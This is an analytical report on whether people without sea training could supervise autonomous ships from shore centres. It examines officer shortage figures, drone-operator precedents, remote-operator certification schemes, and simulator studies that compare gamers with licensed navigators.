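Employers also have a practical reason to look beyond seafarers. The shortfall of about 89,000 officers by 2026 that Krogness cites comes from a 2021 report by two shipping associations, BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping. Their next edition estimates the actual shortage at less than half of that:

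| Officers | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 857,540 | 1,048,980 |
| Needed | 883,780 | 1,088,080 |
| Shortage | 26,240 | 39,100 |
| Shortage as a share of those needed | 3.0% | 3.6% |

According to BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), the shortage is real and has grown. The 89,000 figure was probably not a forecast of unfilled jobs. When BIMCO (2026) announced the new edition, it gave a similar-sounding figure of 113,735 additional officers needed by 2030. This is the number needed in 2030 minus the number available today, so it would become a shortage only if the workforce stopped growing. Closing the gap would take 22,747 more officers a year. The workforce grew by about 38,000 a year between 2021 and 2026, but demand grew slightly faster.

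One objection is that the industry could train more officers. There is now one cadet for every 3.8 qualified officers, compared with one for every 4.8 in 2021. The two associations also found that cadets are having less trouble getting a training place on a ship, but *IMO Sounds Alarm Over Shortage of Training Berths for Future Seafarers* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in November IMO called on shipping companies to provide more of these places. If a lack of places is what limits the supply of officers, companies can help by providing more. There is also a surplus of 56,890 ratings, who have worked at sea but are not officers. A shore centre that could not find officers could train some of these ratings before turning to people who have never worked at sea.

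A strict certificate rule would weaken Nordahl's own argument about recruitment. He says shore work would widen the pool of applicants, for example to people who use a wheelchair and may not be able to work on board. But someone who could never work on board could not complete the sea service for a first certificate. Unless there were another way into the job, this benefit would go only to people who had already qualified.

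A shortage of trained seafarers gives employers a motive to hire people without sea training, but it isn't evidence of whether those people would do the job well.

### What happened with drones

Air forces faced the same question earlier with drones, when they were short of pilots. Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?* reports that the US Air Force began training enlisted airmen to fly large drones and stopped requiring its drone pilots to train first on conventional aircraft. The smaller Shadow drone already had enlisted operators with no aviation experience. Pagan and colleagues put their training at ten weeks and about $347,000 per person, roughly a third of the cost of training a conventional pilot.

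McKinley, McIntire and Funke compared gamers with pilots for the US Air Force in a 2009 report, followed by a journal article in 2011. Wheatcroft and colleagues write that in the early work, gamers and professional pilots were about equally good at controlling and landing a simulated aircraft, and both were better than people with neither background. Pagan and colleagues describe the gamers as equal to the pilots or significantly better on a set of tasks that included landing a simulated Predator, a large military drone. These results are more encouraging for gamers than for office workers with neither background, the group that did worst.

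Wheatcroft and colleagues tested supervision more directly. They briefed 60 people on a drone and standard procedures, then showed them a 33-minute recording of a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The recording paused 21 times, and each time participants had 45 seconds to choose among three options, which always included leaving the automation in control and taking over manually. Two expert drone pilots had decided which option was best. Participants also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10.

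| Group (15 people each) | Correct decisions, out of 21 | Correct in high danger, out of 7 | Total confidence, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gamers nor pilots | 13.5 | 4.1 | 147 |
| Gamers | 14.8 | 4.1 | 173 |
| Private pilots | 15.2 | 4.3 | 159 |
| Professional pilots | 15.7 | 4.7 | 180 |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant, and Wheatcroft and colleagues conclude that aviation experience gives at most a slight advantage. This conclusion overrates the novices, because overall scores rose with flying experience, and professional pilots got about two more decisions right than people with neither flying nor gaming experience. A study with 15 people in each group would probably miss a true difference of that size. Wheatcroft and colleagues also favour gamers because their confidence matched their accuracy best in the most dangerous decisions, but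 the differences between groups were not significant there either.

The result is hard to apply to ships because the pauses signalled to participants that a decision was needed and gave them time to think about it. A supervisor at sea often has to notice the problem first, while the ship keeps moving.

Accident records are weak evidence that non-pilots operate drones more safely than pilots. Pagan and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis in which the Predator, then flown by qualified pilots, had significantly more accidents involving human factors than the Shadow, flown by non-pilots. They suggest that pilots may carry over habits that do not suit remote flying, such as relying on the feel of the aircraft. But the two drones differ in much more than their operators. Investigators linked the Predator's accidents partly to its instruments and sensory feedback, which could have caused problems for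 any operator. They linked the Shadow's accidents partly to training problems and overconfidence, which a sceptic would expect from less experienced operators.

The comparison between drones and ships is strongest for working conditions. Drone operators also lose the sound and feel of the vehicle, and have long quiet periods followed by short bursts of activity. The comparison is weaker for collision avoidance. In controlled airspace, air traffic controllers help keep aircraft apart, whereas ships in open water mostly have to avoid each other without a controller, and often meet small boats that don't broadcast their position. A ferry also carries passengers. But ships are slow, so an unsure operator may have time to ask a colleague.

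Wheatcroft and colleagues note that when the US Air Force opened drone flying to people with little or no flying experience, it still set aptitude requirements and wrote a separate training syllabus for them.

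## The view that operators should be qualified for the remote role, and the skills it requires

People who take a middle position think that time at sea should be neither required nor sufficient for supervising an autonomous ship. They want an authority to test whether a person can do a particular job on a particular vessel and stretch of water, and to certify them only for that. The US Air Force did something similar with drones when it stopped requiring operators to have been pilots of crewed aircraft and set a standard for the drone job itself.

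If operators were certified for a specific remote role, someone certified to monitor a ferry between Lavik and Oppedal could not monitor a cargo ship in the Singapore Strait. A retired captain applying for the ferry job would take the same test as everyone else, including questions about data links that the captain never had to deal with on a bridge. A regulator could also let people without maritime training supervise short, slow crossings before deciding whether they could ever supervise a cargo ship.

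### A certificate for a role, a vessel and a stretch of water

The British pilot scheme extends the existing limits on sea certificates to work ashore. Under MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025), an operator's sea certificate determines the role, vessel and area for which they may keep watch from a remote operations centre. They also need a general certificate of proficiency as a remote operator, followed by training in their company's procedures, their centre and the particular vessel. MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) compares this arrangement to dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place with its thrusters. An officer who runs such a system has a separate certificate for it but is still a master or mate.

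The scheme is voluntary and for now covers uncrewed vessels under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage. MCA's *Generic MASS Remote Operator Training Course* (2026) lists the Royal Navy and the survey company Fugro among the approved course providers as of August 2026. The scheme falls short of the middle view because it excludes newcomers by requiring a sea certificate even at the lower, "operational" level, whose holders may keep a watch but not serve as master. A supporter of the middle view would keep the limits on vessel and area but let candidates prove their knowledge of navigation without a sea certificate.

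DNV, a classification society (a company that inspects ships and certifies them against technical standards), may come closer to this view. It published DNV-ST-0324, *Competence of remote control centre operators*, in August 2021 and replaced it with a new edition in October 2022. The 2021 edition describes base competencies, which manuals and details of the particular system supplement. The standard also has notations for specific operational areas, according to its companion document DNV-RP-0323, *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021). Under that scheme, candidates build competence, spend time in a centre, take an assessment and later recertify. Relevant experience from other industries can, case by case, replace the time in the centre, so a former drone pilot might get credit for past work.

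DNV's summary of the scheme does not list a sea certificate among its elements, but this does not guarantee that people without one would be admitted. An operator with a DNV certificate would also still have to meet any stricter rule set by a flag state. DNV developed the two documents with Kongsberg Maritime, Wilhelmsen, the University of South-Eastern Norway and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. According to DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*, DNV also offers to certify the training centres and their simulators, so it has a commercial interest in the wider use of such certificates.

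One objection to narrow certificates is that ships can leave the area the certificate covers. A ferry that loses power drifts off its route, and a storm can send a cargo ship into a strait its operator has never studied. Narrow certificates would also make a centre less flexible. In the SEAMLESS project's design, another crew takes over when several ships need help at once, and that crew would need certificates for every ship it might receive. Both problems are manageable if someone else in the control room has a wider qualification than the operator.

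### Monitors and navigators in one team

In *CMOROC Appendix E*, a set of competence tables for EMSA, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) assign monitoring of ships of 30 metres or more to a remote navigator and direct control to a remote senior navigator. Similarly, under the MCA's *MGN 703*, British guidance for small uncrewed vessels, the master should be readily available to help and take control when someone else is on watch.

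Such an arrangement could delay the turn in the crossing worked through earlier. The two ships would collide 15 minutes after detection, and an immediate 30-degree turn would leave a gap of 1.1 nautical miles. Suppose the software fails to plan a turn, and five minutes pass while the monitor hesitates, calls the navigator and explains, and the navigator studies the screens. The same turn would then leave about 0.7 miles. That may be acceptable in open water, but in a narrow fjord, where the other ship might appear from behind a headland three minutes away, the navigator would act too late.

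The arrangement also depends on the person at the screens calling the navigator when needed. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes a backup operator, who evaluates the navigational information and decides whether to take control, from a passive one, who stays on standby until the system requests help. If a centre puts a newcomer at the screens and keeps its navigator on standby, the newcomer has the backup role. If the software fails to detect a small sailing boat, it will not request help, and the navigator will hear about the boat only if the newcomer notices it.

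Jung and colleagues expect even the ordinary remote navigator to apply the collision regulations and to "take over manual control from automated systems in all situations". EMSA accordingly requires an STCW certificate from anyone who trains as a remote navigator or engineer, and accepts other backgrounds only for system administrators. Like Britain, it therefore divides the work between junior and senior seafarers, so neither scheme is a precedent for putting a person without sea training on watch.

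A centre that wanted to hire monitors without maritime training would have to decide what they may do alone. If a monitor may only call for help, as a look-out does, any delay leaves the navigator less time to avoid a collision. Letting the monitor slow or stop the vessel before calling gives the navigator more time, but some stops will be needless and a few will be wrong, such as when the ship should stand on (keep its course and speed). A monitor who may steer needs most of what the navigator knows, so the employer gains little by hiring a newcomer. Permission to slow or stop suits a small, slow ferry best.

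### The skills, task by task

*Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis by Lynch (2025), divides the work of supervising an uncrewed vessel on an environmental survey into 421 operations. Lynch compiled the list from training material, design documents and observation of software tests, and three people who had operated the prototype corrected it. Only 55 of the operations belong to a survey that goes as planned, and about 71 per cent of those are checks. Of the 149 operations that concern navigation, 140 arise only when something out of the ordinary happens.

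A newcomer could probably learn the normal job quickly. A certificate would mostly have to cover the other 366 operations. The table lists the skills for each task. Its last column is an inference from what each task involves, because few studies have tested newcomers on these tasks individually.

| Task | Does deck officer training supply it? | What is new ashore | Could a newcomer learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
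| Monitoring | Partly: keeping a look-out and cross-checking instruments | Many camera and sensor feeds, perhaps from several ships | The procedure, yes; staying alert may be hard for anyone |
| Judging collision risk | Yes, this is central to it | Delayed images and distorted distances | The rules and formulas, yes; judging a safe distance takes practice in the same waters |
| Diagnosing faults | Partly: radar, compass and other ship's equipment | Data links and the limits of the navigation software | Yes, perhaps almost as quickly as an officer |
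| Taking control | Partly: relieving another officer on watch | Entering a situation that developed under the software | Yes, for one type of vessel, with repeated simulator practice |
| Ship handling without bodily cues | The handling, yes; doing it without feeling the ship move, no | Motion, wind and engine response seen only on screens | For a small ferry, probably; for a large ship in a gale, doubtful |
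| Radio communication | Yes | Speaking for a ship that the operator is not aboard | Yes, in a separate course |
| Cyber awareness | Little | Attacks on the link and on a ship with nobody aboard | The warning signs, yes; checking a position also needs navigation |
| Teamwork | Yes, with people on a bridge | Working with software and with other centres | Yes |
| Emergency response | Yes, with a crew on board | Directing passengers and rescuers from a distance | The drills, yes; detailed knowledge of the vessel takes longer |

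Remote operation changes even the tasks that officers know best. MGN 703 suggests that operators learn how cameras and screens affect depth perception, and how to allow for delay in the data link when they plot a position or avoid a collision. During a two-second delay, a ship at 12 knots moves about 12 metres, which hardly matters when the other vessel is 3 miles away. A docking ferry at 3 knots moves only 3 metres, but that can be enough to make it hit the quay instead of touching it gently. Officers have to learn this too, although those who know how ships normally move will find it easier to tell when the picture lags.

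A career at sea helps least with fault diagnosis. Jung and colleagues want the monitor to judge how reliable each sensor is and how one piece of information depends on another. The senior navigator must also cope with errors that follow from earlier errors. For example, if the satellite position is wrong, the chart display, the planned track and the software's estimate of the distance to a shoal may all be wrong but consistent with one another. A technician may see the common cause sooner than a captain, who is more likely to catch the false position by checking it against the radar. Cyber awareness is also hard to separate from navigation, because a false satellite position looks the same whether an attacker or a broken receiver produced it.

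Lynch then predicted what could go wrong in each operation and identified 510 possible errors. Nearly half are omissions. In 166 of them the operator fails to act, for example by not taking manual control, and in 76 the operator fails to check something, such as the closest point of approach. Experienced officers can forget checks too, so a certificate of sea service offers limited protection against such errors. However, the count comes from analysis and does not mean that operators will often make these omissions. Lynch rated 94 per cent of all the errors as unlikely.

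An operator taking over control needs several of these skills at once. Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Jung and colleagues ask the senior navigator to "get quickly into the loop" and adapt to the vessel involved, which is harder if a centre's ships handle differently. MGN 703 also includes practice in transferring control between operators, between centres and to a back-up centre. A newcomer can rehearse those transfers as well as an officer can, but deciding what to do with the ship afterwards requires the skills in the other rows of the table.

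Radio skills are easier to learn without a sea career. The MCA already requires operators who use distress and safety radio to hold a certificate for it. But operators need more than fluency in the standard phrases. If the officer of a crossing ship calls to ask what the autonomous ship will do, the operator has to read the software's plan, decide whether to keep to it and answer at once.

### What the lists of skills rest on

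The competence tables in EMSA's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* are based on expert opinion. Over 40 experts from shipping companies, the maritime industry and universities took part in workshops and interviews. They considered a one-hour ferry voyage, a short-sea voyage by a feeder (a small container ship) and a long voyage by a bulk carrier. Jung and colleagues then gave each competence a level from 2, mostly for things an operator must explain, to 5, mostly for things an operator must evaluate or plan. The levels describe how thoroughly an operator should master each skill, not how much the skill reduces accidents.

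A ranking by experts would not necessarily be more conclusive. The drone operators' top attribute, dependability, doesn't help much in choosing between a captain and a gamer. Experts from shipping are also likely to start from what seafarers do now, so they can help identify tasks that an engineer would forget, but are less likely to notice that a traditional skill has become unnecessary. DNV's certification scheme likewise follows what DNV calls the industry's expectations.

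Lynch tried to add some observation by drawing up behavioural markers, which are observable behaviours that help or harm performance. She started from existing lists for ships' officers, pilots, surgical staff and fire commanders, adapted them to a person working with software, and wrote a matching set for the software itself. Positive markers for the operator include evaluating a recommendation before accepting or rejecting it, and acting when traffic or weather exceeds the system's limits. Two experts who train operators of autonomous ships reviewed the lists.

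Access to autonomous ships was limited, so Lynch tried out the behavioural markers on drones. She recorded two one-hour sessions of test flights, in which the operators showed 20 of the 53 markers for people and the software showed 10 of the 41 for machines. Almost half of the recorded instances of operator behaviour were information gathering. Nobody took over from a system that had reached its limits, because the flights went as planned.

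The trial shows that an assessor can recognise some of these behaviours in a real control room, but it gives no evidence on those that matter most in a takeover. Lynch also did not test whether operators who show more markers make safer decisions. She regards training in such skills as the last thing to rely on for safety, after better system design.

To keep a British certificate of proficiency valid, the MCA requires at least 400 hours of remote duty over at least 50 days within five years, and a refresher course. That minimum averages ten days a year. If those days are as quiet as Lynch's two hours of test flights, an operator could meet the duty requirement without ever taking control from the software, and the refresher course would have to provide all the practice at doing so.

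How an authority assesses candidates matters just as much. For tasks such as prioritising work and managing hazards, MCA's *RO Competency Tables M* accepts evidence from one or more of four sources: an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. An assessor could therefore pass someone on these tasks without watching them do the work. That may be harmless for someone who already has a sea certificate, but for a newcomer the assessment would be the main evidence of competence.

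### How fast the COLREGs can be taught

Collision-avoidance rules are the largest piece of maritime knowledge a newcomer would lack, but a short course can teach at least some of them. In *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road*, Dutta and Louis (2026) tested two versions of a computer training program on 30 university students. In each exercise, students view a traffic situation, identify the vessel that poses a risk, report its position, movement and closest point of approach, name the rule that applies and recommend an action.

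Fifteen students used an adaptive version, which changes the difficulty after every exercise. Difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and the program updates it with the formula

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.05 Sₜ

where δₜ is the difficulty of exercise t and Sₜ is the student's score on it, also from 0 to 1. A perfect score raises the difficulty by 0.05. A score of zero leaves it unchanged, so the exercises never get easier. At a difficulty of 0.4, the student faces about 15 ships in daylight and has roughly eight minutes until the closest approach. Higher values bring darkness, more ships and less time. The students started at 0.2 and finished between 0.4 and 0.6. They also got feedback after each exercise, with their errors marked in red and the important radar information highlighted.

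The other 15 students practised at a fixed beginner's level and got feedback only at the end of a quiz. Both groups had an introduction to the rules and answered ten questions before the practice and ten after. The session, including a final survey, took about 90 minutes.

| Measure | Adaptive | Non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Score before practice | 57.1% | 62.3% |
| Score after practice | 74.3% | 61.4% |
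| Seconds per question before | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| Seconds per question after | 79.5 | 99.4 |

The differences after practice were large and statistically significant, and 22 of the 30 students judged the adaptive version more effective after trying both. But the comparison does not show that adapting the difficulty caused the gain, because the adaptive group also had faster feedback and harder practice. Every student in that group had reached the intermediate level, while the other group practised only at the beginner's level. Four of the ten final questions were intermediate, and Dutta and Louis gave them double weight, so they made up 57 per cent of the final score. The first test had no intermediate questions, so the non-adaptive group may also have learned something despite its flat score.

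The 74 per cent score is the more useful result for staffing a shore centre. People with a short introduction and less than 90 minutes of practice could analyse most of a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter, though they still lost about a quarter of the marks. The trainer does not generate cases in which the ordinary pattern changes, such as fog or a vessel engaged in fishing. The students took the second test straight after the practice, so it did not measure what they would remember months later. Dutta and Louis also tested no navigators, so we don't know how far the students were from a professional standard.

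Courses for remote operators are also short. Glasgow Maritime Academy's *USV Remote Operator ROC Training by The World Yacht* lists 40 hours for the operational level. Under the MCA's scheme, however, people who qualify at that level already hold a sea certificate. Forty hours is therefore an estimate of the time needed to teach remote operation to a navigator, and a newcomer would also have to learn navigation.

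Even a perfect score in a trainer would be weak evidence that someone can supervise a ship. Each question signals that a decision is due, as the pauses did in the drone test by Wheatcroft and colleagues. A supervisor who has watched an empty sea for an hour must first notice that something has changed, then find the vessel, recall a rule they may have learned months ago and compare it with the software's planned action. Unlike a student, who must answer every exercise, a supervisor should usually leave the controls alone, and one who has got used to not intervening may fail to do so when necessary.

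A rules test alone is not enough to certify a remote operator, who must also notice problems in time. In an invented example, an operator notices seven out of ten problems in time and applies the right rule to nine out of ten of those, so they handle 63 per cent of all problems correctly. Perfect knowledge of the COLREGs would raise this only to 70 per cent.

A simulator can test both parts if the instructor lets an hour pass without incident and then adds a sailing boat that the software does not detect. Colleges already have bridge simulators, but these imitate the view from a ship, whereas a remote operator works from cameras and charts. *Bridge simulator as a training platform for future remotely controlled MASS navigators* (2024) describes an attempt to adapt one by linking it to scale models on a lake. Steering a model by laptop within sight of it worked very well for berthing. Using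 the simulator's instructor station gave a more reliable connection but no direct view of the model. Using the bridge simulator with a digital twin (a virtual copy of the model) gave navigators a full set of navigational equipment. Scaling remained a problem because a small model turns and stops much faster than a ship.

The lake trials concerned steering. To certify someone for supervision, an examiner would need to test the candidate on the screens and software of the centre where they will work, without the candidate knowing whether or when a fault will occur.

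## How people without sea training compare with navigators in simulators

The most direct comparison comes from the Shore Control Lab, a full-scale prototype of a remote operations centre built by researchers at NTNU. They put 16 licensed navigators and 16 gamers in charge of simulated ferries. After the participants had watched for a while, the researchers created traffic that the navigation system could not handle. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports on the whole experiment. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses part of the experiment's data to work out when people fail to prevent a collision.

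### Sixteen navigators and sixteen gamers

The navigators worked on ferries along the Norwegian coast. Eleven held a Class 1 certificate, which allows an officer to become master of a ship of any size, and the other five held lower classes. They were a demanding comparison group for the gamers because ferry officers already know short crossings and small-boat traffic. Cheng and colleagues define the gamers only as people who regularly played computer or console games, so the group could have included recreational sailors.

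The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, which NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. It is 8.4 metres long and moves at 3 knots. The other boats were 7 metres long and travelled along the canal at about 5 knots. Participants had a map of the whole canal, a close-up of each ferry and a main view for steering. They steered with a joystick and used a panel to switch between automatic and manual control.

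The researchers varied five conditions, each with two levels:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Experience | Navigator or gamer |
| Monitoring before the incident | 5 or 30 minutes |
| Load | One ferry and fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries and fifteen other boats |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds |
| Warning from the system | On or off |

Veitch and colleagues describe the last condition as whether participants had a decision support system. They had each participant deal with two incidents, a handover and then a takeover. Cheng and colleagues call both a takeover, whether or not the system gave a warning.

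### A ferry that stops in the wrong place

In the collision scenario, the ferry crosses the canal by itself until boat A comes within 40 metres. The ferry detects boat A, slows down and stops to let it pass. This puts the ferry in the path of boat B, which the system cannot deal with at the same time. If the participant does nothing, boat B hits the ferry.

Boat B starts either 20 or 60 seconds from the point of collision, or about 51 or 154 metres away at 5 knots. The ferry needs more than 5 seconds to move its own length at 3 knots, and longer if it starts from rest. In the 20-second version, participants therefore have less than 15 seconds to notice boat B, realise that the ferry will not avoid it, choose a direction and switch to manual control.

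Cheng and colleagues used the simulator's log to measure how long participants took to switch to manual control, how far the ferry was from both boats at that moment, and how close the boats came afterwards. They counted a distance as safe if it was greater than 15.4 metres, the combined length of the ferry and the other boat. In interviews, they asked participants whether they had noticed the danger in advance and had a plan for avoiding the collision.

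The table shows the share of sessions in which the participant took control before a collision.

| Time to act | One ferry, warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, warning | Three ferries, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In ten sessions, all of which gave participants 20 seconds, the boats collided before the participant took control. In three more, they collided afterwards. The published percentages and collision counts fit a total of 32 sessions, 18 with 20 seconds and 14 with 60. If this reconstruction is right, eight sessions combined three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning, and in all eight the boats collided before the participant took control.

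Cheng and colleagues then tested which conditions affected how long participants needed to take control. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Condition | p-value |
|---|---|
| Available time | Below 0.0001 |
| Warning | 0.007 |
| Load | 0.035 |
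| Length of monitoring | 0.16 |
| Experience | 0.99 |

Experience had no significant effect on any of the other measures either. Available time affected all of them except whether participants had noticed the danger in advance, which none of the five conditions significantly affected. The length of monitoring was significantly related to the distances and to whether participants had a plan, but Veitch and colleagues describe its effects on performance as minor.

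Cheng and colleagues combined the results in a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions to outcomes through conditional probabilities. They left out experience because it had no significant effect. In the model, the chance of taking control in time and at a safe distance from both boats is 69 per cent with 60 seconds available and 20 per cent with 20 seconds.

The ferry handling that followed was poor. With every condition equally likely, the model gives a 12 per cent chance of adequate handling, a 75 per cent chance of inadequate handling and a 13 per cent chance of failure. Adequate handling required both a plan and a safe distance of 15 metres from both boats, which is a lot to ask for in a 100-metre canal. Veitch and colleagues write that neither group "excelled over the other", but most participants handled the ferry badly by this measure, so the gamers did not match a high professional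 standard.

### No significant difference does not mean no difference

Cheng and colleagues claim only that the two groups did not differ significantly, and they suggest splitting experience into smaller parts, such as knowledge of traffic and skill with the interface. An experiment of this size cannot prove that gamers are as good as navigators, although an employer could easily read the result that way.

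Suppose the time that people take to take control has a standard deviation s in each group, which is a measure of how much individuals differ. In a simple comparison of 16 people with 16 others, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages (its standard error) is

s × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.35s

A difference becomes significant at about twice this value, or 0.72 standard deviations. Because chance can make the observed difference smaller than the true one, the true difference must be about one standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the true difference is half a standard deviation, the chance is only a little better than one in four. These figures are rough, because the test Cheng and colleagues used also takes the other conditions into account, which can improve the odds.

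The p-value of 0.99 for experience means that the two groups' average times were almost identical in this sample. But even if the averages had been exactly equal, the 95 per cent confidence interval in the simple comparison would run from 0.72 standard deviations in favour of the navigators to 0.72 in favour of the gamers. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 10 seconds, one group could really be 7 seconds faster than the other, which could decide whether the boats collide when there are 20 seconds to act.

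The uncertainty is even greater for collisions, because a collision either happens or does not. If each group had 16 sessions and the ten collisions before anyone took control were split two to eight, one group would have had four times as many collisions as the other. Yet Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would give a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

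The scenarios also gave experience little chance to affect the results. Everyone who had 60 seconds took control in time, and nobody who had 20 seconds, three ferries and no warning did. If the reconstruction of 32 sessions is right, these two situations account for 22 of them. In another two, participants had 20 seconds, one ferry and a warning, and both took control in time. Outcomes varied only in the remaining eight sessions. Giving participants 30 or 40 seconds might have separated the groups better.

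To show that gamers are good enough, researchers would need an equivalence test. They would decide before the experiment how large a difference they could accept, then check afterwards whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the limit were half a standard deviation and the groups really were equal, they would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence. With 16 in each group, the simple comparison could not demonstrate it, because the interval would always be too wide.

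The limit also has to suit the vessel. Five seconds could be decisive in the canal but would hardly matter in the crossing worked through earlier, where the ships would collide after 15 minutes. A limit in seconds would also leave out the quality of the manoeuvre, which matters more when the operator has plenty of time to choose it.

The experiment provides evidence against a very large advantage for navigators. If their average time had been two standard deviations better than the gamers', 16 people in each group would almost certainly have been enough to show it. The sample was also large enough to detect the effects of available time, load and warnings. The gamers were able to use the controls, which counts against the claim that a person without sea training would be helpless at them.

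### What the canal did not test

Stopping is usually safe for a slow ferry, but in this scenario it created the danger. Once the ferry lay in boat B's path, the participants could not fix the problem by pressing a stop button and had to work out where to move the ferry. That makes the gamers' result a little more impressive than if they had only needed to recognise trouble and stop.

The scenario still required little knowledge of the COLREGs. Participants had to move a small ferry out of the way of a boat they could see on the screen. A gamer can work out how to do this from the geometry, and a navigator's knowledge of the rules adds little. Participants did not have to identify a fishing vessel by its lights, decide how long to hold course and speed, or agree on a passing with another ship by radio.

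The scoring would also have missed some of that knowledge. Cheng and colleagues scored distances and asked whether participants had a plan, but did not score whether the manoeuvre followed the COLREGs. In the earlier crossing, turns to port and to starboard left the same closest distance, so they would have scored equally on the distance measures, although the turn to port was more dangerous.

The equipment may have helped the gamers, who probably had more practice with joysticks and simulated worlds. The navigators may have been better at judging traffic, and the two advantages could have cancelled out. If so, an office worker with no experience of games or ships would have neither advantage and might do worse than both groups. In the drone experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues, people with neither flying nor gaming experience had the lowest score, though the differences were not significant.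 The NTNU experiment had no such group, so it is weak evidence about people without sea training in general.

The training tool Dutta and Louis tested covers the rule-based reasoning that the canal scenario left out. Its answer form copies the report that a naval officer on watch gives to a captain who is not on the bridge. A newcomer monitoring the screens would need to give much the same report when calling a navigator. A better test would combine this reasoning with supervision by giving laypeople and navigators a long, quiet watch that ends in an encounter where they need to know the rule to choose the right action.

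Cheng and colleagues list other simplifications. Boats and speeds varied less in the simulated canal than in a real one, each condition had only two levels, and people may behave differently when nobody can get hurt. The result therefore supports the weak claim about slow ferries more than the strong one about cargo ships. Even for the ferry, it shows only that gamers reacted about as quickly as navigators to one kind of incident.

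### Why the preprint favoured gamers

*Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), a preprint released a year before the final article, was more favourable to the gamers. Its abstract reported that skill influenced performance "when combined with Multitasking and Decision Support, favoring gamers", whereas the published abstract reported that both groups showed transferable skills and neither did better than the other.

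The two statements can both be true because the preprint describes an interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on another. In an invented example, navigators score 70 with one ferry and 50 with three, while gamers score 60 both times. Both groups average 60, but gamers do better with three ferries and worse with one. A researcher could therefore report from the averages that neither group excelled, or from the interaction that gamers cope better with several ferries. The preprint's abstract does not give the size of the real effect or mention any situation in which navigators did better.

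The gamers' advantage is plausible, because many games require players to switch quickly between views and use on-screen prompts. But small experiments often produce such results by chance. Five conditions make ten pairs, and if no pair truly differed and the ten tests were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result. Dividing 32 people by skill, number of ferries and decision support also leaves only about four in each combination.

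Veitch and colleagues do not explain the change in either abstract. Both describe 32 participants and the same levels of monitoring time, number of vessels and available time, so they probably analysed or presented the same data differently. They also dropped a second interaction, between vigilance and time pressure, and now describe the effects of monitoring time on performance as minor. The effects of supervising three vessels, having little time and lacking decision support appear in both abstracts, so they are more dependable than the gamers' advantage.

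The published article should take precedence over the preprint because it is later and peer-reviewed. The preprint still circulates as the fourth paper in *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), a doctoral thesis about the Shore Control Lab, so people may keep citing the experiment as evidence that gamers are better. The interaction is better treated as an idea for a new experiment with enough participants to test it.

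### Displays that novices found hard

Norway's Institute for Energy Technology and the technology company Kongsberg also compared gamers with navigators. *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) reports two simulator exercises in which participants supervised one or three ships. Workload was higher with three ships. Display design affected how well navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly challenging for the novices.

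This last finding suggests that the NTNU comparison may not hold on other displays, because some may be harder for novices than for navigators. An officer using an unfamiliar screen can rely on knowing how ships normally meet and pass, whereas a newcomer may have to work this out from the screen. There were hints of the opposite in the NTNU preprint, where gamers appeared to do better under some combinations of load and decision support. Neither result is firm enough to show which group will do better on a given interface, but both are reasons to test operators on the screens they will use.

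Workload is also different from performance. A novice may find a task exhausting and still do it correctly, or find it easy because they haven't noticed a nearby boat. But a novice who is already working hard in ordinary traffic will have less attention left when something goes wrong.

A related study by the same institute and company, *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023), recorded where eight trained navigators looked while supervising three ships, but tested no novices. Designers who rely on such data alone may build a display that suits people who already know what to look for.

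The Norwegian results are not fully independent. The institute, Kongsberg Maritime and NTNU were partners in a research project, Land-based Operation of Autonomous Ships, which also helped to fund the analysis by Cheng and colleagues. Kongsberg has a commercial interest in remote operation, although the finding about novices does little to support hiring them. A replication by a group unconnected to the project would be useful.

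### Students on a simulated bridge in Berlin

Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested 16 laypeople for *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023). All were students at the Technical University of Berlin, and none had any boat licence. After a training session, the students sailed a simulated 75-metre coaster (a small coastal cargo ship) through the Isefjord in Denmark. They sat in a mock-up of the ship's bridge, with a view of the water ahead and a chart on a tablet. Each student sailed two routes, steering one by hand and leaving the other to an autopilot.

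The researchers froze the simulation without warning three times on each route. Each time, they hid the screen and asked questions about the situation. Two questions tested each part of situation awareness. For example, students had to give the number of vessels within half a nautical mile (perception), mark the ship's position (comprehension) and give the next change of course (prediction). Half the students also had a heavy load of side tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number when a phone rang.

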